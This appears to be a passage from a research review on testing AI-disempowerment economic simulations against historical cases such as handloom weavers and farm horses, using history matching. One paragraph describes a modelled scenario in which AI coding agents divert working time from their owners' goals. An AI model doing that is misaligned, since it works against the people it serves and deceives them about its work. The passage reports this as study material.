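Some researchers use the past to set the scale of their models, but they use totals for whole economies. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) examines how automation would strain public finances in the European Union. It models shocks that raise the share of private-sector tasks done by machines by 1, 5 or 10 percentage points. The benchmark is the fall of about 5 points in labor's share of corporate income worldwide between 1975 and 2012. At that pace, a 10-point shock would equal about 74 years of change happening at once.

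That gives a sense of scale, but labor's share is a weak target because it can fall for reasons other than automation, such as rising profit margins. It also averages over those who gained and those who lost, so it would hide the gap between British weavers and building laborers, for example.

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) has the same limitation. In its model, when AI grows by 5 percent a year, labor's share declines gradually, much as it has in the past. At 40 percent a year it collapses, because displacement outruns the creation of new tasks. The match with the historical trend at 5 percent is poor evidence for the result at 40 percent, since the trend includes no period in which labor's share collapsed across a whole economy. Data on a trade that did collapse, such as handloom weaving after 1835, would be more relevant to the 40 percent case.

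Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, uses better data for a different purpose. He uses measured data to set how much investment returns vary between households, and his simulated economy then produces a realistic concentration of wealth, with the richest 1 percent holding about 24 percent. This checks how the model handles wealth accumulation, but not how it handles automation's effects on workers. A wealth tax sharply reduces inequality in the simulation, which does not model whether people could get the tax passed. Under the disempowerment thesis, people who have lost their economic influence may no longer be able to do so.

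The least reliable parameters are in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), which models AI systems that divert some of their working time from what their owners want. To set parameters for one version, the researchers asked language models to assess an imaginary British economy of 10,000 identical software firms, each using an AI coding agent for 1,000 hours a year. The answers differed even on what counted as diversion. They can be used to show how the paper's model behaves under plausible-sounding values, but they are not measurements of real AI systems.

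### Simulations with politics

Few simulations include politics. In *LLM Economist* (2025), simulated workers controlled by language models elect one worker each year to set tax rates. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other and left the third about 25 percent worse off. With 100 workers, the leader changed almost every year. Votes affect incomes through the tax rates, but every worker keeps one vote however poor they become, so the simulation can't show whether losing income leads to losing influence.

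*AI Behavioral Science* (2025), a research agenda, describes a model by Acemoglu and colleagues of the choice between redistributing income, regulating automation and repressing protest. In the model, automation and repression are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more worthwhile. The Swing riots are an obvious case to compare with this theory, since both harsh repression and a wider franchise followed them.

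Other modelers acknowledge that their models leave out politics. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026), which proposes a measure of human welfare for governing AI, holds its main parameters fixed. One limitation it lists is that inequality can cause political instability, which would constrain further automation.

### Couplings that nobody has checked

The table lists the main links between areas in these models, along with two that the disempowerment thesis needs and the simulations lack.

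| Coupling | Where it appears | What sets its strength |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of work to wages | Stiefenhofer; Hu and colleagues | An assumed curve; fixed raises and cuts |
| AI's cost to people's jobs | Fofanah | Stylized values |
| Delegation to skill or decision capacity | Sahoo; *The enrichment paradox* | Doubtful citations; modern studies of skills |
| Automation to labor's share of income | *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*; *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* | Economy-wide trends |
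| Votes to taxes and incomes | *LLM Economist* | Choices made by language models |
| Lost income to lost political voice | None of the simulations | – |
| Protest to the speed of automation | None of the simulations | – |

As of October 2026, none of these couplings appears to have been checked against a past displacement episode in any published simulation of AI disempowerment. The first two are the easiest to check, since economists have already compared models of tractors and power looms with the historical record. The last two are harder because the evidence consists of a few comparisons between places and a few political histories.

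Another coupling, central to the thesis of Kulveit and colleagues, is that a government's sources of revenue affect how it treats its citizens. The decline of the displaced trades can't test this, because none of them paid a large enough share of any government's taxes.

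## Turning the measured trajectories into tests for a model

To check a coupling against the past, a modeler has to decide how far a simulation can stray from the record before it fails. No simulation matches the record exactly, partly because the record itself contains errors. Epidemic modelers have handled this with history matching, which discards, over several rounds, the parameter values that could hardly have produced the record and keeps the rest, rather than searching for the best values. *Bayesian History Matching of Complex Infectious Disease Models Using Emulation* (Andrianakis, Vernon and colleagues, 2015) applied the method to a simulation of HIV in Uganda with 22 adjustable parameters and 18 recorded outcomes. After nine rounds, a run with the remaining values had a 65 percent chance of fitting all 18 outcomes.

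### The rejection rule

For each recorded value, the modeler calculates a score:

score = gap between record and model / √(measurement² + model form² + chance²)

The three terms under the square root are standard deviations, the typical sizes of three kinds of error. The modeler squares and adds them because independent errors seldom all have the same sign, so the combined error is smaller than their plain sum. The modeler rejects parameter values that score above about 3.

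Measurement error is the likely distance between the recorded value and the true one. The statistician George Henry Wood's headcounts of British handloom weavers are probably accurate to within about 20 percent. Treating that as two standard deviations gives a measurement term of 10 percent. Official counts of American farm horses differ by 2 or 3 percent, so 3 percent is a reasonable term for them.

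Model form covers the error that would remain even with the best parameter values, because every model leaves things out. A modeler who sets this term to zero may distort the parameters to make up for what is missing. It is also the hardest term to estimate. Andrianakis and colleagues would ideally ask experts who know the model's defects, but for illustration they used 10 percent of the variance in the model's output. *Calibrating Agent-Based Models using Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (McCulloch, Ge and colleagues, 2022) calculates it from how much the model's errors vary across parameter values. Both shortcuts give more leeway to a model whose output swings widely, at least in the first rounds. This is a problem when testing disempowerment models, because strong couplings produce wide swings. It seems better to fix the allowance in advance as a share of the recorded value, and the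 tests below use 5 percent.

Chance is the variation between runs with identical parameter values. Modelers estimate it by repeating the run until the spread of results settles, which took about 30 repetitions for McCulloch and colleagues' simulation of territorial birds and about 200 for a simple simulated society. In a simulation of 1,000 workers who each have a 5 percent chance of leaving every year, the number left after ten years typically varies by about 2.6 percent. With 240,000 workers it would vary by less than 0.2 percent. These figures count only luck that affects workers independently. Wars and trade slumps affect a whole occupation at once and do not average out, so the tests below allow 5 percent for chance too.

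If the modeler replaces a slow simulation with a fast statistical approximation, the approximation's error becomes a fourth term. *Improving Policy-Oriented Agent-Based Modeling with History Matching*, the Covid-19 study, needed an approximation because running its simulator on all 2.56 million candidate settings would have taken about two and a half years. A model of a single trade with a few equations would not need one.

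The cut-off of 3 comes from Pukelsheim's rule, under which any continuous distribution with a single peak has at least 95 percent of its probability within three standard deviations of the average. The right parameter values should therefore seldom score above 3 if the three allowances are realistic. *Robust Calibration of Non-Perturbative Models with History Matching* (2026) points out that the score, unlike the similar-looking chi-squared statistic, does not assume that errors follow a particular distribution. It does assume that the errors are independent.

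As an example, suppose a model has weavers leaving their trade at a constant rate and starts from the recorded 240,000 in 1820. To reach the recorded 60,000 in 1845, they must leave at 5.4 percent a year, and the model then has 123,000 weavers in 1832. Wood has 227,000, so the gap is about 104,000. Ten percent of 227,000 is 22,700 and 5 percent is 11,350, which gives

√(22,700² + 11,350² + 11,350²) ≈ 27,800.

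The score is 104,000 / 27,800, or about 3.7, and the modeler rejects this exit rate.

The right cut-off depends on the version of the formula. McCulloch and colleagues divide the squared gap by the sum of the squared errors but still reject above 3, which is equivalent to a cut-off of about 1.7 in the formula used here. This lowers the statistical guarantee from 95 percent to about 85. Their procedure still worked well on artificial data, keeping the right parameter values in 90 of 91 trials where they knew those values.

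Most tests involve several recorded values, and researchers usually judge a model by its worst, or highest, score. The Covid-19 study did this, tightened the cut-off from 3.0 to 2.5 over four rounds, and kept less than 1 percent of the candidate settings. It made no allowance for measurement error or model form, which is easier to defend for public health data that officials updated almost daily than for a count of weavers. With many recorded values, the worst score can also exceed 3 by chance. Andrianakis and colleagues mention using the second- or third-highest score instead.

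A model fails as a whole only when no parameter values pass the test. The modeler can then raise the allowance for error in the model's form until some values pass, and the allowance needed indicates how inadequate the model is.

The three tests below are simple arithmetic on published data series. They are not published results, and a modeler with better error estimates could get different scores.

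### Test 1: exit rates

Cotton handloom weavers left their trade at about 0.5 percent a year from 1820 to 1832, 6 percent from 1832 to 1835 and 11 percent from 1835 to 1845. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell by about 3 percent a year from 1920 to 1940, 6 percent in the 1940s and 10 percent from 1950 to 1958. The simplest model of decline has a constant exit rate, and the rate that minimizes its worst score is about 4.2 percent a year for weavers and 4.6 percent for horses.

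| Group and year | Recorded | Best constant rate | Gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weavers, 1832 | 227,000 | 143,000 | −37% | 3.0 |
| Weavers, 1835 | 188,000 | 126,000 | −33% | 2.7 |
| Weavers, 1845 | 60,000 | 82,000 | +37% | 3.0 |
| Horses and mules, 1940 | 14.5 million | 10.1 million | −30% | 3.9 |
| Horses and mules, 1950 | 7.8 million | 6.3 million | −19% | 2.4 |
| Horses and mules, 1958 | 3.3 million | 4.4 million | +30% | 3.9 |

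A constant rate fails for horses. For weavers, its worst score is right on the cut-off because their numbers are less certain. But a constant rate misses all three of the weavers' figures badly, and the worst score reflects only one of them. Andrianakis and colleagues also describe a version of the test that combines the scores. If the errors are independent, the modeler can add up the squared scores and compare the total with a high percentile of the chi-squared distribution, which is about 11 for three figures. The weavers' total is at least 23 for any constant rate, so a constant rate fails for them too. That total is somewhat too high if Wood's errors in 1832 and 1835 had the same cause.

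Allowing 10 percent for model form instead of 5 would bring each group's worst score below 3. But it would also mean accepting models that are off by 30 percent or more, which is generous for a headcount. Because the allowance can change the result, the modeler should choose it before seeing the scores.

The middle rate for weavers is the least reliable. A 10 percent error in each headcount makes a rate measured over three years uncertain by almost 5 percentage points, so the 6 percent rate could easily be 2 or 10. The other two rates are uncertain by only 1 to 1.5 points. Modelers should use the contrast between the first and last periods and ignore the steepness of the change between them.

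Csorba gives a count of horses and mules for every year from 1940 to 1958, and these counts show that the annual rate of decline rose and then fell. It was 2.6 percent at the start of the 1940s and about 8 or 9 percent in the late 1940s. It peaked at 12.6 percent between the 1951 and 1952 counts, then fell to 6.3 percent between the 1957 and 1958 counts.

The slowdown probably reflects which animals were left. By 1956 about 15 percent of the horses and mules on farms did no farm work or were used only for riding. Many others belonged to farmers with a few acres of cotton or tobacco, who could not afford a tractor. A model in which the exit rate only rises would miss the slowdown, but the test is not strict enough to reject it. If the peak rate had continued, 2.7 million animals would have been left in 1958 instead of 3.3 million, a score of 2.4.

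Both declines suggest that the exit rate depends on how far the machine has spread. Weavers and horses left slowly until machines supplied more than half of the output or pulling power, and left fastest when machines supplied most of it. A modeler could include this dependence in a model, but the evidence for it is weaker than it seems, because the machine shares for the later years partly come from the same headcounts as the exit rates.

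### Test 2: machine share and headcount

The hand weavers' share of British cotton cloth fell from 90 percent in 1820 to 45 percent in 1832. If total output and output per weaver had stayed the same, the trade would have needed half as many weavers, or 120,000. Wood's headcount fell by only 5 percent. A model with fixed demand therefore underestimates the number of weavers by 107,000, which gives it a score of 3.8.

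For 227,000 weavers to produce 45 percent of the cloth at the same output per person, total output must have grown by a factor of about 1.9:

(227,000 / 240,000) / (45 / 90) ≈ 1.9

Allen's calculations count against the idea that weavers shared the remaining work and each wove about half as much, an assumption that might otherwise save the fixed-demand model. He assumed a constant 300 lb of yarn per weaver and got numbers close to Wood's, which would not have happened if output per weaver had halved between 1820 and 1832. Weavers also seem to have worked longer hours as their piece rates fell.

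The result also depends on the machine share. If power looms wove 45 percent of the cloth in 1832 instead of 55 percent, the fixed-demand model would predict 147,000 weavers and score 2.9, just inside the cut-off. But Allen's estimate of the share rises to 71 percent by 1835, which suggests that 55 percent is, if anything, too low.

The test rejects a model without growing demand, but it puts only loose limits on how fast demand grew. Given the uncertainty in the headcount, any growth between about 20 and 160 percent over the twelve years would pass. The test also can't identify why demand grew, because cheaper cloth, new export markets and a larger population would all have the same effect on the number of weavers. If the price of cloth had fallen by a third (an invented figure) and this had caused all of the growth, the demand elasticity would have been about 1.6. If half of the growth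 had come from new markets, the elasticity would have been much lower. A modeler who wants to use the elasticity for AI needs prices and export figures as well as headcounts to separate these causes.

### Test 3: the exponential wage rule

Stiefenhofer's rule ties the human wage to the fraction a of all labor that AGI does:

wage = w₀ × e^(−λ × a)

He proposed this for an economy in which AGI could do any work, not for a single trade with one machine. But a modeler might well take a value of λ from a displaced trade, so it is useful to see what happens in that case.

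Acemoglu and Johnson report that weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820, by which time power looms wove 10 percent of the cloth. If pay exactly halves at a machine share of 10 percent, λ is ln 2 / 0.1, or about 6.9, and pay halves again with every further 10 percentage points. At 55 percent, the share in 1832, pay would have halved five and a half times, to about 2 percent of its peak.

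The test needs a wage series that covers the whole fall. Schulze-Gaevernitz's *The Cotton Trade in England and on the Continent* reprints one for Bolton from the parliamentary committee of 1834. In the table, the machine shares are rough interpolations from Allen's figures, and the last column uses a λ of 6.9.

| Years | Weekly pay in Bolton | Oatmeal it bought | Machine share | Recorded pay as share of peak | Pay under the rule |
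|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1797–1804 | 26s 8d | 142 lb | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1804–11 | 20s | 115 lb | under 1% | 75% | 98% |
| 1811–18 | 14s 7d | 79 lb | about 5% | 55% | 71% |
| 1818–25 | 8s 9d | 64 lb | about 15% | 33% | 35% |
| 1825–32 | 6s 4d | 48 lb | about 40% | 24% | 6% |

The rule matches the record well around 1820, where λ was chosen to fit, but not in the last period. It gives a weekly wage of 20 pence for 1825–32, when the recorded wage was 76 pence. With a 20 percent allowance for errors in the wage figures, the score is 3.5. The gap is wider if pay is measured by the oatmeal it could buy, which in the last period was 34 percent of the amount at the peak. Wood's series gives a similar result to the Bolton series, with pay in 1830 at 31 percent of its 1806 level.

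Some weavers earned much less than those in Bolton, who made a cloth that power looms could not yet weave. Schulze-Gaevernitz mentions wages as low as 2 or 3 shillings (24 to 36 pence) a week. Those weavers had probably also earned less than the Bolton men at the peak, and their pay was still far above the 7 pence that the rule gives for a machine share of 55 percent.

Adding a floor on pay would make the model more realistic, because people will not work for less than they need to live on if they have any alternative, such as poor relief. But a floor would not help with the first two rows after the peak, where pay fell by a quarter and then by almost half while power looms wove hardly any cloth. Schulze-Gaevernitz thought the first cause of the decline was exports of British yarn, not the power loom. The yarn let weavers on the Continent, where food was cheaper, compete with British ones.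 Crowding into the trade and the postwar slump probably contributed too. Fitting λ to the whole fall attributes the losses from all these causes to machines.

Fitting λ only to the 1820s gives about 0.7 instead of 6.9, because Wood's figures fall from 99 to 75 pence between 1820 and 1830 while the machine share rises from 10 to about 50 percent. In Stiefenhofer's model, if human and AGI wages have the same scale and AGI does half of all work, people keep 71 percent of labor income when λ is 0.7 and 3 percent when it is 6.9. Data from the same trade can therefore lead to either forecast, depending on which decades the modeler uses.

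The weavers' record is therefore a good reason to reject the rule for a single trade, but it is a poor source for λ in Stiefenhofer's own setting. Weavers' pay may have stopped falling partly because some of them could leave the trade or their children could do other work. If AI took over all kinds of work at once, nobody could switch trades, and pay might fall further than it did in Bolton.

### Candidate targets

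The table lists the measured trajectories that seem most usable as targets, in the order income, numbers and political voice. The exit rate errors assume an error of 10 percent in each count of weavers and 3 percent in each count of horses. The margins for robots come from the study by Frey and colleagues, and those for young women's employment from the study by Feigenbaum and Gross. Most of the other errors are rough judgments.

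| Target | Period | Value | Error | Data quality | What it would rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weavers' weekly pay | 1806–20 | Down 59% | About ±15 points | Fair; scattered reports, mostly of good workers | Pay that falls only after machines do much of the work |
| Weavers' weekly pay as share of peak | About 1830 | 24–31% | About ±10 points | Fair | Pay that keeps halving as the machine share rises |
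| US farm household income relative to other households | 1950 to 1990s | From about half to rough equality | About ±10 points | Fair; the definition of a farm changed | Income that never recovers while the group shrinks |
| Telephone operators aged 26 and over, chance of having any job ten years after a cutover | 1920–40 | Down about 7 points | A few points | Good, but only one operator in six was linked | Displaced incumbents who all find other work |
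| Weavers' exit rate | 1820–32, 1832–35, 1835–45 | 0.5%, 6%, 11% a year | ±1, ±5 and ±1.5 points | Fair | A constant exit rate |
| Farm horses' exit rate | 1920–40, 1940–50, 1950–58 | 3%, 6%, 10% a year | Under ±1 point | Good | A constant exit rate |
| US farm workers' exit rate | 1910–40, 1940s, 1950s | Under 1%, 2.5%, 5% a year | About ±1 point | Good within one series | Exits that depend only on machines |
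| Young women's employment rate after a cutover | 1920–40 | No change, though operator jobs fell 50–80% | ±0.8 points | Good | Lost entry jobs that always become lost employment |
| Weavers' requests for wage regulation | 1808–35 | Refused in 1808, 1811 and 1835 | None in the dates | Good for outcomes, weak for influence | Legislative success that starts high and falls with pay |
| Riots per recorded threshing machine | 1830–32 | 0.4 to 6.4 | A factor of 16 | Weak on size, better on direction | Displacement that never leads to protest |
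| Republican vote per additional robot per 1,000 workers | 2012–16 | Up 1.3 points | 0.6 to 2.1 | Fair | Voters who do not react to automation |
| Federal payments per US farm, after inflation | 1950–2000 | Up about thirtyfold | Large swings with crop prices | Good for money, weak for influence | Support per member that falls as a group shrinks |

The targets for numbers are the strongest and those for voice are the weakest. None of the voice targets follows displaced people from losing income to losing influence, because the data on the riots, the robot vote and the farm payments cover parishes, counties and the farmers who stayed. These targets can be used to reject a model that gets the direction of a political effect wrong, but not to determine how strongly income affects voice.

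A modeler should leave some rows out when choosing parameter values. Andrianakis and colleagues suggest checking the surviving values against outcomes not used in the matching. For example, a modeler could choose values that fit the weavers' pay and headcounts, then check whether the same model produces a rise in farm households' income once other jobs are available. The equations should stay the same, but the inputs would change because demand for food grows much less than demand for cotton did.

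### Counting one measurement twice

Several of these series share the same measurement, and a model that fits two such series has passed only one test. Test 2 avoids this problem up to 1832, because Allen's machine share and Wood's headcount come from separate records until then. After 1832, Allen calculated the machine share from the headcount, so a model that starts from the right total of yarn and reproduces the 60,000 weavers of 1845 will automatically reproduce the machine share of 95 percent.

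The horse data have a similar problem, because tractors' share of pulling power depends on how many animals were left and so can't independently confirm the headcount.

Repeated figures are easy to mistake for independent observations. Suppose a modeler treats Wood's unchanging 240,000 for 1820 to 1831 as twelve separate measurements, each with an independent error and a standard deviation of 10 percent. The standard deviation of their average would seem to be only 2.9 percent (10 / √12). A model that is off by 10 percent would then appear to be 3.5 standard deviations off instead of 1, and the modeler would wrongly reject it.

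The 1834 committee gives Bolton wages of 26 shillings and 8 pence for 1797–1804, and the 1835 report gives nearly 27 shillings for the same years. These figures are probably another case of the same evidence printed twice, so their agreement does not make them more reliable.

Judging a model by its worst score gives some protection against double counting, because a copy of a bad score does not make the worst score any worse. Using the second-worst score removes that protection, because one unreliable measurement that appears twice can supply both the worst and the second-worst score. Andrianakis and colleagues describe a more thorough solution, which is to specify how the errors in different outcomes are correlated, but they add that this information is often hard to obtain. For the weavers, a modeler could instead keep one row from each set of linked figures.

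### The cases that historians remember

The strongest objection to using these targets is that the cases are not a random sample. Handloom weavers are famous because their trade collapsed. Suppose, for illustration, that twenty trades were mechanized and four collapsed, and that historians wrote at length about those four and only one of the others. A model calibrated on the five well-known trades would predict collapse 80 percent of the time, when the true rate was 20 percent. Its couplings would also be too strong, because the sample would overrepresent trades in which a small machine share went with a large loss.

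The objection applies to the measurements as well as to the choice of trades. Parliament collected the Bolton wages because weavers were in distress, and witnesses who wanted help had reason to overstate their past pay and understate their current pay. Trades that shrank quietly prompted fewer inquiries, so there is less data on them for calibrating a model.

The same model should also have to reproduce cases that did not end in collapse. The growing cotton trade seems to have absorbed displaced hand spinners in the cotton districts, though not in the country as a whole, so that test would have to be local. American farms kept adding horses as railways spread, and most of the men already in English bootmaking kept their work.

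Linen weaving in Ulster is an especially useful test because weavers there worked by hand until the 1850s, although the power loom was already available. A model in which a machine spreads at a fixed speed after its invention would predict that they lost their work at least a decade before they did. To match the actual timing, the model must let cheap labor delay the machine's adoption or account for linen being harder to weave by power.

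These additions are still a modeler's choices, and anyone who wanted weak couplings could pick only cases where workers did well. A better method is to choose cases by what a machine replaced, before knowing what happened to the workers. Feigenbaum and Gross did this for telephone operators. They selected cities by size, so their results include mild effects as well as harsh ones. Vipond's classification of English occupations would allow something similar for a whole economy. A researcher could list every occupation whose main task a machine took over between 1851 and 1911, record how fast each one shrank, and check whether a model produces collapses about as often as they occurred. The censuses she used did not record wages, so this would test a model's predictions of employment but not of income.
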